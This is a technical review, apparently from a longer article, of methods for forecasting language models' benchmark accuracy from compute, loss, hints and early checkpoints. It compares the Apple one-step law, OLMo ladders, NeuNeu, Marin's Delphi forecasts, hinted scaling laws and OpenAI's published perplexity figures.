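| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
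| LBPP (harder programming) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Before rounding, each curve had the lower error on six benchmarks. The one-step law had the better average because its largest errors were smaller. When the researchers fitted the law to the average score over ten benchmarks, its prediction was off by 1.2 points.

The GSM8K forecast is among the best evidence for the law, even though it had the largest error. With the constants that Krajewski and colleagues published, their more general law, given below, puts the GSM8K score at about 38% for the largest fitted run and 61% for the largest target. A forecast within 6 points therefore captured most of a rise of about 23 points. The corresponding rise on ARC-Easy is only from 73% to 80%, so a forecast within 1.9 points is less impressive.

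The law assumes that a model with enough compute would score 100%, but errors in a benchmark's answer key can prevent this. Krajewski and colleagues tried adding a constant to the right-hand side, which sets a lower ceiling. The error fell from 1.5 points to 0.2 on PIQA, from 3.0 to 0.8 on HellaSwag and from 2.6 to 1.7 on LAMBADA. But on WebQS, where the target models scored only about 23%, the fit put the ceiling at 51%, which the researchers think is probably wrong.

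The fitted ceiling stayed at 100% on seven benchmarks, so the formula was unchanged for them. The error on LBPP still fell from 1.5 points to 0.7, presumably because the researchers used a different fitting procedure for this test. A one-point difference in error between two curves is therefore weak evidence that one has the better shape.

These forecasts also took far more compute than a typical ladder. The fitted runs at 20 tokens per parameter used about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOPs in total, nearly 90% of the largest target's compute. A developer could train far fewer models than this research project did, but the largest fitted run alone used 15% of the largest target's compute. The whole OLMo ladder used 1.3% of the compute of its 13B target.

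### Other ratios and repeated attempts

For models with different ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues replaced compute with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues without its floor. To test it, Apple's researchers held out every run above 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and every run with 160 tokens per parameter, and fitted the law to the rest. The average error on the held-out runs was 1.8 points, or 6.4% of the score.

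The constants for ARC-Easy show what over-training costs:

−ln Q = 1533/N^0.375 + 2923/D^0.381

A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, has a predicted accuracy of 73%. Spending the same compute on a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 160 tokens per parameter lowers the predicted accuracy to 69%.

A further version covers programming tests in which a model gets several attempts at each problem. Here Q is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts:

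ln(−ln Q) = a + b ln C + c ln k + d ln C ln k

The last term is included because extra attempts help more as the model gets better. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to HumanEval results with up to 32 attempts and at most 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. Beyond those limits, its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average.

The one-step law is also easier to apply to programming tests because it requires only the scores. Task loss has an obvious definition on a multiple-choice question, but a programming problem has many correct solutions, so a forecaster who wants to measure task loss must first decide which text to measure it on.

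The constants still depend on the training data, so a developer who changes the data has to fit new ones, as in the two-stage method. The researchers trained a second set of models on C4 alone, at 44 compute budgets, and the law fitted the eight benchmarks on which those models scored well above chance.

### Do two fits compound their errors?

Krajewski and colleagues argue that the two-stage method is less accurate because step 2 amplifies the errors of step 1. To test this, they applied the method to their own models, first predicting the loss on the right answer and then mapping that loss to accuracy with either a straight line or a sigmoid. The second column of the table shows each method's typical error on the runs used for fitting, and the last two columns show the error on the larger target models.

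| Method | Fitting error, points | Forecast error, points | Forecast error, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step law | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0% |
| Broken power law | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7% |
| Two-stage, straight line | 2.3 | 4.4 | 6.7% |
| Two-stage, sigmoid | 1.7 | 4.7 | 6.4% |

Krajewski and colleagues describe these figures as averages over all benchmarks. But for the two direct methods, the forecast errors equal the averages over just five benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. So the comparison seems to leave out mathematics, programming and every other test with written answers.

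The researchers also write that the two-stage curves often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse, which would point to compounding errors. That happened on ARC-Challenge, where the two-stage sigmoid fitted better than the broken power law. On average, though, both two-stage methods fitted the small models worse than the direct methods did, so part of the gap was there before any extrapolation.

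A two-step forecast is also a curve from compute to accuracy, so using two steps doesn't in itself add error. It differs from a direct fit in how the forecaster chooses the constants. Step 1 minimises the error in loss, regardless of whether the target lies on a flat or a steep part of the link between loss and accuracy. A direct fit minimises the error in transformed accuracy. The errors of two separate fits can add up, as they did for ARC in the OLMo ladder, or partly cancel, as they did for Social IQa.

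The methods in this comparison also differ in more than the number of steps. The one-step law has two constants and a fixed ceiling of 100%, while the sigmoid link alone has four constants, including a ceiling that must be estimated from small models. Krajewski and colleagues also describe leaving out runs with near-chance accuracy only for the direct curves. Chen and colleagues fitted their straight line only to models above that range, and a line also fitted to the flat part of the curve will be too shallow. The broken power law is better evidence for predicting accuracy directly, because it has many constants and a free ceiling but still had less than half the forecast error of either two-stage method.

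Krajewski and colleagues report only the combined error of steps 1 and 2 on the target models, so their results don't show how much compounding matters. For each of several losses, their sigmoids from loss to accuracy explained more than 95% of the variation among models they had already trained, but this fit doesn't show how well the sigmoids extrapolate.

A poor mapping from loss to accuracy can by itself cause errors as large as those that Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors compounding across the two stages. The sigmoids that Hu and colleagues tested were off by 3.56 points on average even when given the true loss, although they also had to fit many training sets at once.

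### Why the OLMo one-step fit did worse

Bhagia and colleagues report an average error of more than 30 points for their one-step fit. Their results for individual benchmarks imply a much smaller average, although the fit failed completely on CommonsenseQA. Even so, predicting accuracy directly did not help them as it helped Krajewski and colleagues, and three differences may explain why.

Bhagia and colleagues' formula has seven constants, which they fitted to sixteen finished models. The Apple team fitted fewer constants to many more models. Their law for varying ratios of training tokens to parameters has four constants, and their law for a single ratio has two.

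Another difference is how far the tests extrapolated in compute. The OLMo targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, compared with at most 6.7 times in Apple's main test. The OLMo targets also had far more tokens per parameter than any ladder model, whereas Apple's main test kept that ratio fixed.

The third is the treatment of weak models. The fitted MMLU curves put several of the sixteen ladder models within 5 points of chance. Bhagia and colleagues kept them, so some of the few data points were needed to locate the flat bottom of the curve. Krajewski and colleagues removed such runs and estimated the chance level separately.

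Of the three, Krajewski and colleagues varied only distance on its own. They lowered the boundary between fitted and target runs to as little as 6 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the largest target used more than 600 times that much compute. They counted a forecast as a success if its relative error was below 10%. The one-step law succeeded over the widest range of boundaries, closely followed by the broken power law, while the two-stage methods needed much larger fitted runs.

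They also cite an earlier long-range direct forecast, in which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average log pass rate on HumanEval from models with a thousandth of its compute. The length of the extrapolation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the OLMo result. The number of fitted constants seems a better explanation, at least for CommonsenseQA. The fitted curve there did not depend on model size, a typical result of fitting too many constants to too few points.

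### NeuNeu: extrapolating from past accuracy

NeuNeu is a neural network that predicts accuracy without a fixed formula. Hu and colleagues got an average error of 1.99 points with it over 66 tasks. For example, given an accuracy of 50%, a gap of one unit of compute, an accuracy of 60% and a gap of five units, it predicts the accuracy five units after the last measurement.

Because compute is measured as the gap between measurements, the network is never given the absolute size of the training run, so it can apply what it learned from small models to larger ones. While training the network, Hu and colleagues randomly deleted 40% of the past measurements and merged the gaps around them, which helped it handle irregularly spaced checkpoints.

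A second part of the network compresses the probabilities a model assigns to the validation tokens into a single list of numbers. Two models with the same average loss can have different lists, for instance when one predicts every token moderately well and the other predicts most tokens very well and a few very badly.

Hu and colleagues estimate that about 90% of NeuNeu's improvement over the sigmoid comes from replacing it with a network that takes past accuracies as input, and the other 10% from the token probabilities. NeuNeu is thus mainly a way of extrapolating a learning curve.

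The network also gives a range for each forecast by predicting five percentiles of accuracy, from the 10th to the 90th. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles should contain 80% of the true accuracies, and it contained 77.6%. Krajewski and colleagues give no such ranges for their law.

The researchers then used the forecasts to predict which of two partly trained models would finish with the higher score. NeuNeu was right for 76.6% of pairs, and the sigmoid for 63.7%.

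NeuNeu's advantage was greatest on unfamiliar models. Hu and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and on OLMo-Hybrid-7B, which combines a transformer with recurrent layers. The sigmoid and a broken power law had about four times as much error on these models as on new runs of familiar models. Larger errors were to be expected, because the new models had different training data, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found shifts the curve from loss to accuracy. NeuNeu takes the new model's own early scores as input, so it can adjust to the shift.

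A fairer baseline would also have used those early scores. The closest one in the study is LC-PFN, an existing network that extrapolates learning curves of all kinds. It was given the same first fifth of each run but did only about as well as the sigmoid, so training specifically on language-model runs seems to matter. Hu and colleagues also left 13 of the 66 tasks out of NeuNeu's training, and NeuNeu still predicted them better than sigmoids fitted to those tasks.

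Unlike a two-stage fit, NeuNeu needs the first part of the target's own training run and a large collection of past runs, which is publicly available. In the tests, that first part was a fifth of the target's training, whereas the OLMo ladder used only 3.2% of its 7B target's compute. Hu and colleagues tested NeuNeu only on multiple-choice tasks.

### Scoring models on written solutions

Patel and colleagues replaced general loss with measurements on worked solutions to benchmark questions. The model reads a question and a solution instead of writing its own answer, and at every token the program compares the model's predictions with the actual next token. A model that can't solve the problem itself may still assign a fairly high probability to the right next step once it has read the earlier ones.

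The program calculates ten quantities at each token. They include the loss, the rank of the solution's token among the model's predictions, whether that token is in the model's top five, and how spread out the predictions are. It averages each quantity in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare tokens or to tokens where the model is uncertain:

proxy metric = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

Here mₜ is the quantity at token t and wₜ is its weight. Ten quantities and eight weightings give 80 proxy metrics. Patel and colleagues use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using the whole solution.

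The method needs only the text of a solution, which a human expert could write. In the experiments, large language models wrote all the solutions, and the researchers kept those with wrong final answers to imitate imperfect experts.

In the first test, the researchers ranked 18 reasoning models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They learned a weighted combination of the 80 metrics from scores on four benchmarks, then used it to rank the models on the other two. They repeated this for all 15 possible pairs of test benchmarks, each time learning the weights from a random 60% of the models. The table gives the average rank correlation with the true scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

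| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge (loss on solutions, weighted by the solution writer's own probabilities) | 0.33 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics | 0.78 |
| All 80, linear combination | 0.81 |

Loss on web text is a weak baseline here because the 18 models come from six families and have had six kinds of post-training, which can change how well a model solves problems without a matching change in its loss on web pages. The test was also easier than ranking only new models, because the final ranking included the models used for learning. But rBridge is also computed on solutions and did no better than general loss, so the choice of what to measure on a solution clearly matters.

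In a second test, the metrics were used to rank the 25 DataDecide training sets. Measured on models with 4 million parameters, which take about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, they identified the better of two sets more than 85% of the time. Ranking by benchmark scores takes roughly 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. However, Patel and colleagues report the best of their 80 metrics on this same ranking, so a developer who had to choose a metric beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

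The third test, which is the closest to a two-stage forecast, extrapolates 18-fold along OLMo-3-7B's training, from 80,000 steps to 1.4 million. This is the test in which the exponential link overshot on HellaSwag. For each benchmark, the researchers chose the proxy metric that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints and fitted a power law from it to accuracy. They compared this power law with the exponential link from general loss and with a sigmoid that uses only the number of steps. Errors are in points.

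| Benchmark | Proxy metric | General loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

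The proxy metrics had less than half the average error of the other two methods, but they had the lowest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. Each figure compares one forecast with one checkpoint, so errors of 0.0 or 0.1 points are partly luck. Predicting accuracy directly from the number of steps was hardly better than predicting it through general loss, so there is little evidence that leaving out the intermediate variable is enough to improve a forecast.

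The comparison may also cover only half of a real forecast. Patel and colleagues fit a curve relating accuracy to each metric and evaluate it at the final checkpoint. Their description suggests that they used the metric's measured value there, which a developer would have to predict first. The metrics seem predictable. On six harder benchmarks, power laws fitted to the first 350,000 steps predicted the metrics at four times as many steps, with an average error of 3% of each metric's range. But the researchers didn't forecast accuracy on those benchmarks.

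Unlike a two-stage fit, this method requires a written solution for every question and a choice among 80 metrics. The best metric differed between tasks and uses, and Patel and colleagues did not systematically test how much the results depend on how it is selected. The forecast above also required data from the first 6% of the target model's own training run. To make a forecast before training starts, a developer would have to fit the curves to a ladder of smaller models instead, and Patel and colleagues have not yet tested whether the same power laws hold across model sizes.

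## Delphi: forecasting generated answers when small models score near zero

Benchmarks that require a model to write its own answer are hard to forecast from a ladder, because small models get almost none of the questions right. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford in 2024, dealt with this in its Delphi suite by fitting step 2 to other developers' models. In November 2026, Stanford researchers used the same suite in *Hinted Scaling Laws* to test a different solution, making the questions easier until small models can answer some.

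### One recipe from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs

Marin released the Delphi suite of models in May 2026. A single recipe sets each model's learning rate and other settings from its size and compute budget. As Meta did for Llama 3, Marin trained several model sizes at each of the smaller budgets to find the best division between parameters and tokens. Some of these models are deliberately far from the usual ratio of tokens to parameters. One has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, while the usual ratio would have given 1.6 billion parameters and 32 billion tokens for the same compute. The largest model in the suite has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, or about 25 tokens per parameter.

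The recipe is meant to prevent the tuning problems that Lourie and colleagues found in small models. It lowers the learning rate for longer runs, multiplying it by (2.5 billion / tokens)^0.3, which is 0.74 for the lopsided model and 0.19 for the largest one. The optimiser, AdamH, also keeps the overall size of the weights in each main matrix constant during training, so developers don't have to choose a weight decay. Because there are fewer settings to get wrong, a badly tuned small model is less likely to distort the fitted curve.

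### A loss forecast registered before the run

Before the largest run, Marin registered a forecast of that run's final loss, based on runs with about 300 times less compute. According to Marin, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

The forecast was accurate relative to the improvement in loss as well as to the total, which includes a floor that more compute can't reduce. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of that improvement, although its constants come from other data. Under that law, loss would fall from about 2.42 nats for the best model at 3 × 10^20 FLOPs to 2.03 for the largest Delphi model. An error of 0.2% of the total is then 0.004 nats, or about 1% of the fall.

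Registration matters because a forecaster has many choices, such as which curve to fit, which small models to leave out and which loss to use. If eight reasonable versions of a method each have a 20% chance of landing within a point of the true score, and their errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. A researcher who tries all eight after the target model is finished and reports the best will therefore usually seem to have an accurate method.

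Bhagia et al. and Xu et al. both compared versions of their methods on the models they were forecasting, and Meta published its forecast together with the result. A forecast published before the training run can't benefit from choosing a method after seeing the result. Publishing forecasts in advance also makes failures visible, provided the developer reports every such forecast, not just the successful ones.

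Marin has since registered forecasts for two larger mixture-of-experts models. The first has 129 billion parameters, uses 16 billion of them for each token, and took 10^23 FLOPs to train. Marin registered a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and the model's final loss was slightly lower. Hall (2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*) puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss was between 2.23 and 2.25. That error is small but could be up to five times as large as Delphi's.

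The other forecast is for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them used for each token, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, 25 times as much as the largest Delphi run. Marin predicted its score on Paloma, a collection of validation text from many sources, again from runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during the run.

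The recipe did change during training. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, marks changes to the data mix and two extensions of the context length on the model's loss curve, which ends on November 5, 2026. A lower bound is a weaker test than a forecast for a fixed recipe. If the model does better than predicted, the scaling law may have been accurate and the changes helpful, or the law may have underestimated performance from the start. Only a result worse than the forecast would clearly count against the law.

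### From a smooth score to MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K

Marin also forecast three benchmarks in two steps, each through a score that improves smoothly even in small models.

| Benchmark | Smooth score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | log-probability of the answer choice | accuracy |
| HumanEval (programming) | bits per byte of a reference answer | problems solved in one attempt |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | bits per byte of a reference answer | exact matches with the right number |

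Marin fitted the sigmoid for step 2 to models outside the ladder, because most of the ladder's models would have supplied points only on the sigmoid's flat end. It evaluated Delphi alongside the Qwen 3, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families and its own earlier model, Marin 8B. The idea of using public models comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which built scaling laws from about 100 of them instead of training a ladder.

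Some of the outside models used for Delphi are stronger than the target, whereas none of the Llama 2 models that Meta used was stronger than its target. Marin therefore only had to read the forecast off a part of the curve that the outside models already covered. A developer training the strongest model can't do this, because there are no stronger models to use.

The outside models were trained on different data, which can shift the curve. Measuring bits per byte on the benchmark's own solutions only partly corrects for this. For example, an outside model trained on problems like those in GSM8K could solve more of them than a Delphi model with the same bits per byte, and including it would make the forecast too high.

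The Stanford researchers repeated the GSM8K forecast on the ten original compute budgets, with one model at each. One of them, Percy Liang, co-founded Marin, so the check was not fully independent. They used a loss law with compute as the only input for step 1, and a sigmoid from 0 to 100% for step 2. Their measurements of bits per byte differed from Marin's by 0.84% on average and by 2.09% at most, even though they used different prompts and a different subset of the problems.

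Fitting both curves only to the smaller Delphi models produced a forecast that was almost flat at zero and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven outside models corrected the sigmoid fit. Forecasts were still poor when several of the larger Delphi models were left out, because step 1 then predicted bits per byte inaccurately and the target was on a steep part of the curve.

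An accurate forecast of general loss therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast of task loss. Both forecasts here came from the same ladder, and the one for general loss was within 0.2%. GSM8K solutions are short and all of one kind, so a small change in a model's mathematical ability can shift their bits per byte while hardly affecting its average loss on ordinary text. The Stanford team also had only one model per budget for this test, which makes the fit noisier.

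### Why small models stay near zero

Below about 10^21 FLOPs, accuracy on Marin's benchmarks stays near chance. The problem is worse when the model has to write the answer. A slight preference for the right options raises a weak model's score on a multiple-choice test, but on GSM8K the model has to produce the right number, usually after several steps of arithmetic. Every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOPs solves 0.5 to 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the model at 10^23 FLOPs solves 25.9%.

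An invented example shows why the rise is so late. Suppose a problem takes eight steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the answer:

| Chance of getting a step right | Loss per step | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.4% |
| 60% | 0.51 | 1.7% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 43% |

Loss falls by about a quarter between the first two rows, but the chance of solving the problem rises by only 1.3 points.

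Krajewski and colleagues left out weak models, which requires a ladder with large models. Heineman and colleagues forecast only bits per byte, from which a developer can't tell how many problems the model will solve. Another option is to let each small model try every problem many times. This quickly takes a lot of compute, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs about 10,000 attempts to produce ten successes.

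### Three ways to give a hint

The method in *Hinted Scaling Laws* keeps both the small models and the usual scoring, but gives the models help. A number H, the hint level, sets the amount. At H = 0 the benchmark is unchanged. The researchers tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation: the prompt includes the first part of a correct solution. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30% of it.
- Masking: the prompt includes the whole solution, but with some words hidden at random. At H = 0.3, 70% of the words are hidden.
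- Logit mixing: a stronger model, the teacher, influences each token that the small model writes.

For truncation and masking, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution so that a model couldn't simply copy it.

Logit mixing works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities:

mixed score = model's score + H × teacher's score

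Suppose that the small model scores the wrong number 2 units higher than the right one, and the teacher scores the right number 4 units higher. If these are the only two candidates and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, the right number has a probability of 12% at H = 0, 50% at H = 0.5 and 88% at H = 1. As H grows further, the small model's scores matter less. In the Delphi experiments, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a context that contained the reference solution and a request to solve the problem another way.

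Accuracy rose smoothly with every kind of hint. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upward solved more than 7% of the GSM8K problems. Truncated solutions helped little until most of the solution was visible. Even when only the final answer was missing, no model below 10^22 FLOPs got more than 12% right. Hints help only models that can use them, so the researchers turned to logit mixing for the weakest models.

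### One formula for compute and hints

A larger model and a bigger hint have much the same effect on accuracy, so the researchers describe both with one formula:

accuracy = max(F, b + (A − b) / (1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))))

Here C is the base-10 logarithm of compute. A is the highest accuracy, which may be below 100%, and b is the lower end of the sigmoid. F is a floor that keeps the predicted accuracy flat until the sigmoid rises above it. The researchers fit all six constants together, using every small model's score at every hint level. To forecast a larger model's accuracy, they plug in its compute and set H to 0.

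Above the floor, raising H by one unit has the same effect in the formula as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁). If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, a hint of 0.5 would have the same effect as multiplying compute by about 32. Small models with large hints can therefore show the shape of the rise in scores that larger models will have without hints.

This depends on the exchange rate being the same for weak and strong models. Plots of the measured scores mostly support that, since the lines of equal accuracy are roughly straight and parallel. The match is closest for logit mixing. For masking, the lines flatten among the smallest Delphi models, so the formula fits less well there.

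### Not every hint is informative

Making a benchmark easier doesn't by itself help a forecast. As a control, the researchers considered a program that simply hands over the right answer with probability H. A model's accuracy is then

H + (1 − H) × accuracy without hints

Two models that solve nothing on their own would both score 30% at H = 0.3, even if one were much closer to solving the problems. The researchers prove more generally that if a model's hinted accuracy depends only on H and its unhinted accuracy, the hinted scores can't improve the best possible forecast, because anyone who knows the rule can calculate them from the unhinted scores. To be useful, a hint has to produce different scores for models that do equally badly without it.

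Letting a model try each problem k times and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds does separate such models. The researchers treated this method as another hint, in which each doubling of k raises H by one. Forecasts from this method were generally better than those from unhinted accuracy, but worse than those from combining truncation and masking.

### The GSM8K forecast

The researchers used logit mixing as the hint and fitted the formula to Delphi models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the largest model's score of 25.9%. A sigmoid fitted to the same models' accuracy without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs.

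The plain sigmoid can also overshoot, as it did when fitted to only the three smallest models, which were trained with at least 5,600 times less compute than the target. When every score is near zero, small random differences between the scores determine the fitted sigmoid.

This plain sigmoid goes directly from compute to accuracy, so its failure is not evidence against forecasting through loss. The fairer comparison is with the two-stage forecast fitted to the ladder alone, which missed by 16 to 24 points. But that test used only one model per budget, and hinting also does worse with only one. The Stanford team had trained extra copies of the smaller models from different random seeds and averaged three at each budget below 10^23 FLOPs. Over nine choices of which models to include in the fit, logit mixing missed by an average of 3.3 points with the extra copies and 10.2 without them. Much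 of logit mixing's accuracy therefore came from reducing noise, which might also have helped the two-stage forecast.

With all the copies, the largest of the nine errors was 6.6 points, in a fit that used models with at most 0.03% of the target's compute. The forecasts stabilized once the fit included models with about 0.2% of the target's compute.

However, the hinted forecast wasn't registered in advance. The largest Delphi model already existed, and the researchers chose their formula after looking at hinted scores for the whole ladder. They also scored only the first 256 GSM8K problems. A score of 25.9% on 256 problems has a sampling error of 2.7 points, so the forecast's error, which was under 3 points on these problems, could be larger on the full test.

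Truncation and masking were much less accurate on their own when the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest fitted model. One method's forecasts were far too high and the other's were far too low, so the researchers averaged the two. The average did well partly because the errors offset each other, which may not happen on another benchmark.

### Contest mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam

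The researchers also tested the average of truncation and masking on two harder benchmarks. The first was the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The second was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many disciplines. No Delphi model was strong enough for these tests, so the researchers used four families of post-trained models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-3) and forecast the performance of each family's largest model from its smaller ones. For these families, C is the logarithm of the parameter count.

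The hinted forecast had a median error of 4.3 points across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 21 for a plain sigmoid. It was closer for the largest model in 17 of 19 tests. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5 on AIME, where the plain sigmoid used the two smallest models to predict that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly every problem. That version solved 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3.0 points.

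The median of 21 points for plain forecasts covers only cases in which a family's small models fail and its large ones begin to succeed, which is the situation hinting is meant for. For the main comparison, the researchers left out cases in which all of a family's models scored above zero, where a plain sigmoid should do better, and cases in which every model scored zero, which are trivial to predict.

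These families are also poor substitutes for a ladder. Their developers didn't train them with one recipe and a fixed relation between parameters and tokens, so an error could come from the formula or from differences between the models. Two-stage forecasts have the same problem. Bits per byte on the solutions followed parameter count much less regularly in the post-trained families than in Delphi, and the researchers judged the two-stage method infeasible for them.

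Logit mixing also gave unexpected results on Qwen2.5, where smaller models could score higher than larger ones at the same hint level. The larger models were more confident, so the teacher had less influence on them. At H = 1, when the teacher and the model favored different next tokens, the teacher's choice ranked first after mixing 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the teacher's logits to match each model's reduced the forecast error for the 32-billion-parameter model from 6.4 to 4.8 points. The researchers devised this correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

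Hints can also help rank models with similarly low scores. The researchers took seven models that each solved less than 1% of AIME problems and seven that correctly answered 1.7 to 3.0% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. One hinted attempt per question ranked the models about as well as five or six unhinted attempts. Ranking by loss on the reference solutions worked less well, scoring 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. These models come from different families, and the result fits what Patel and colleagues found when they ranked reasoning models by loss on written solutions.

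### What a developer needs for hinting

Logit mixing requires a good teacher with the same tokenizer as the ladder models, and access to the scores that the teacher and the ladder model each give every token. Delphi uses the Llama 3 tokenizer, so a suitable teacher already existed. A developer with its own tokenizer would have to train a teacher or rely on truncation and masking.

The evaluation is also larger than usual. With 256 problems, 29 hint levels, 32 attempts and three copies of each model, logit mixing requires generating about 700,000 answers per compute budget. If every answer ran to the limit of 512 tokens, the teacher alone would use about 6 × 10^18 FLOPs. That is twice the compute of the smallest Delphi run, but less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the largest.

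All three methods, as the researchers used them, need a correct written solution to every problem. GSM8K comes with solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had frontier models write solutions, kept those with the right answer, and had a model rewrite them without stating that answer. They used only 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, partly because they kept only text questions for which they could obtain a correct solution. This selection favours questions that existing models can answer. A problem that no person or model has solved has no solution on which to base a hint.

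## OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves: what loss says about a finished model

Most forecasts described so far were for base models. Developers then post-train these models, now with a large amount of reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts problems, and training raises the probability of the kinds of attempts that earn a reward. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published base-model losses for several generations of their flagship models. Comparing these losses with the finished models' abilities shows how well the relationship between loss and capability holds after post-training.

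### Capabilities on OpenAI's loss scale

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models and setting safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's own figures as a first step. The figures are log-perplexities (another name for loss), which OpenAI measured on a fixed set of held-out code from its codebase.

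Pachocki also connects points on this scale with capabilities. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Log-perplexity | Model or capability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | "further transformative capabilities" expected |

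This is an informal step 2, with thresholds in place of a fitted curve. A sigmoid predicts a score for every loss, so its error can later be measured in points, but it would be hard to show that a model with a loss of 0.69 lacked "further transformative capabilities". The fall from 0.76 to 0.69 is about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which makes a noticeable improvement plausible but doesn't indicate what kind.

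The known thresholds also come from models that already existed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The model at 0.76 presumably also had the latest post-training, so we can't tell from its mathematical results how much its low loss contributed.

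OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer's tokens were 3% longer on code (an invented figure) and OpenAI didn't correct for this, the change alone would have raised GPT-4o's loss by almost 0.03. That would have hidden a real improvement, because the two models' published losses differ by less than 0.01.

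### A break in loss without a break in capability

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how OpenAI's loss had changed over time. It fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 7.1 times as fast after that, by 0.156 a year. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between about 4 and 10.

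These lines relate loss to calendar time rather than compute, so they can't replace step 1. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, has a loss of 0.761, and getting from there to the next threshold, 0.70, would take about five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the steep part may not last. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. gw offers this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as established fact. If it is right, part of the recent fall is a one-time recovery, and extending the line would predict too low a loss.

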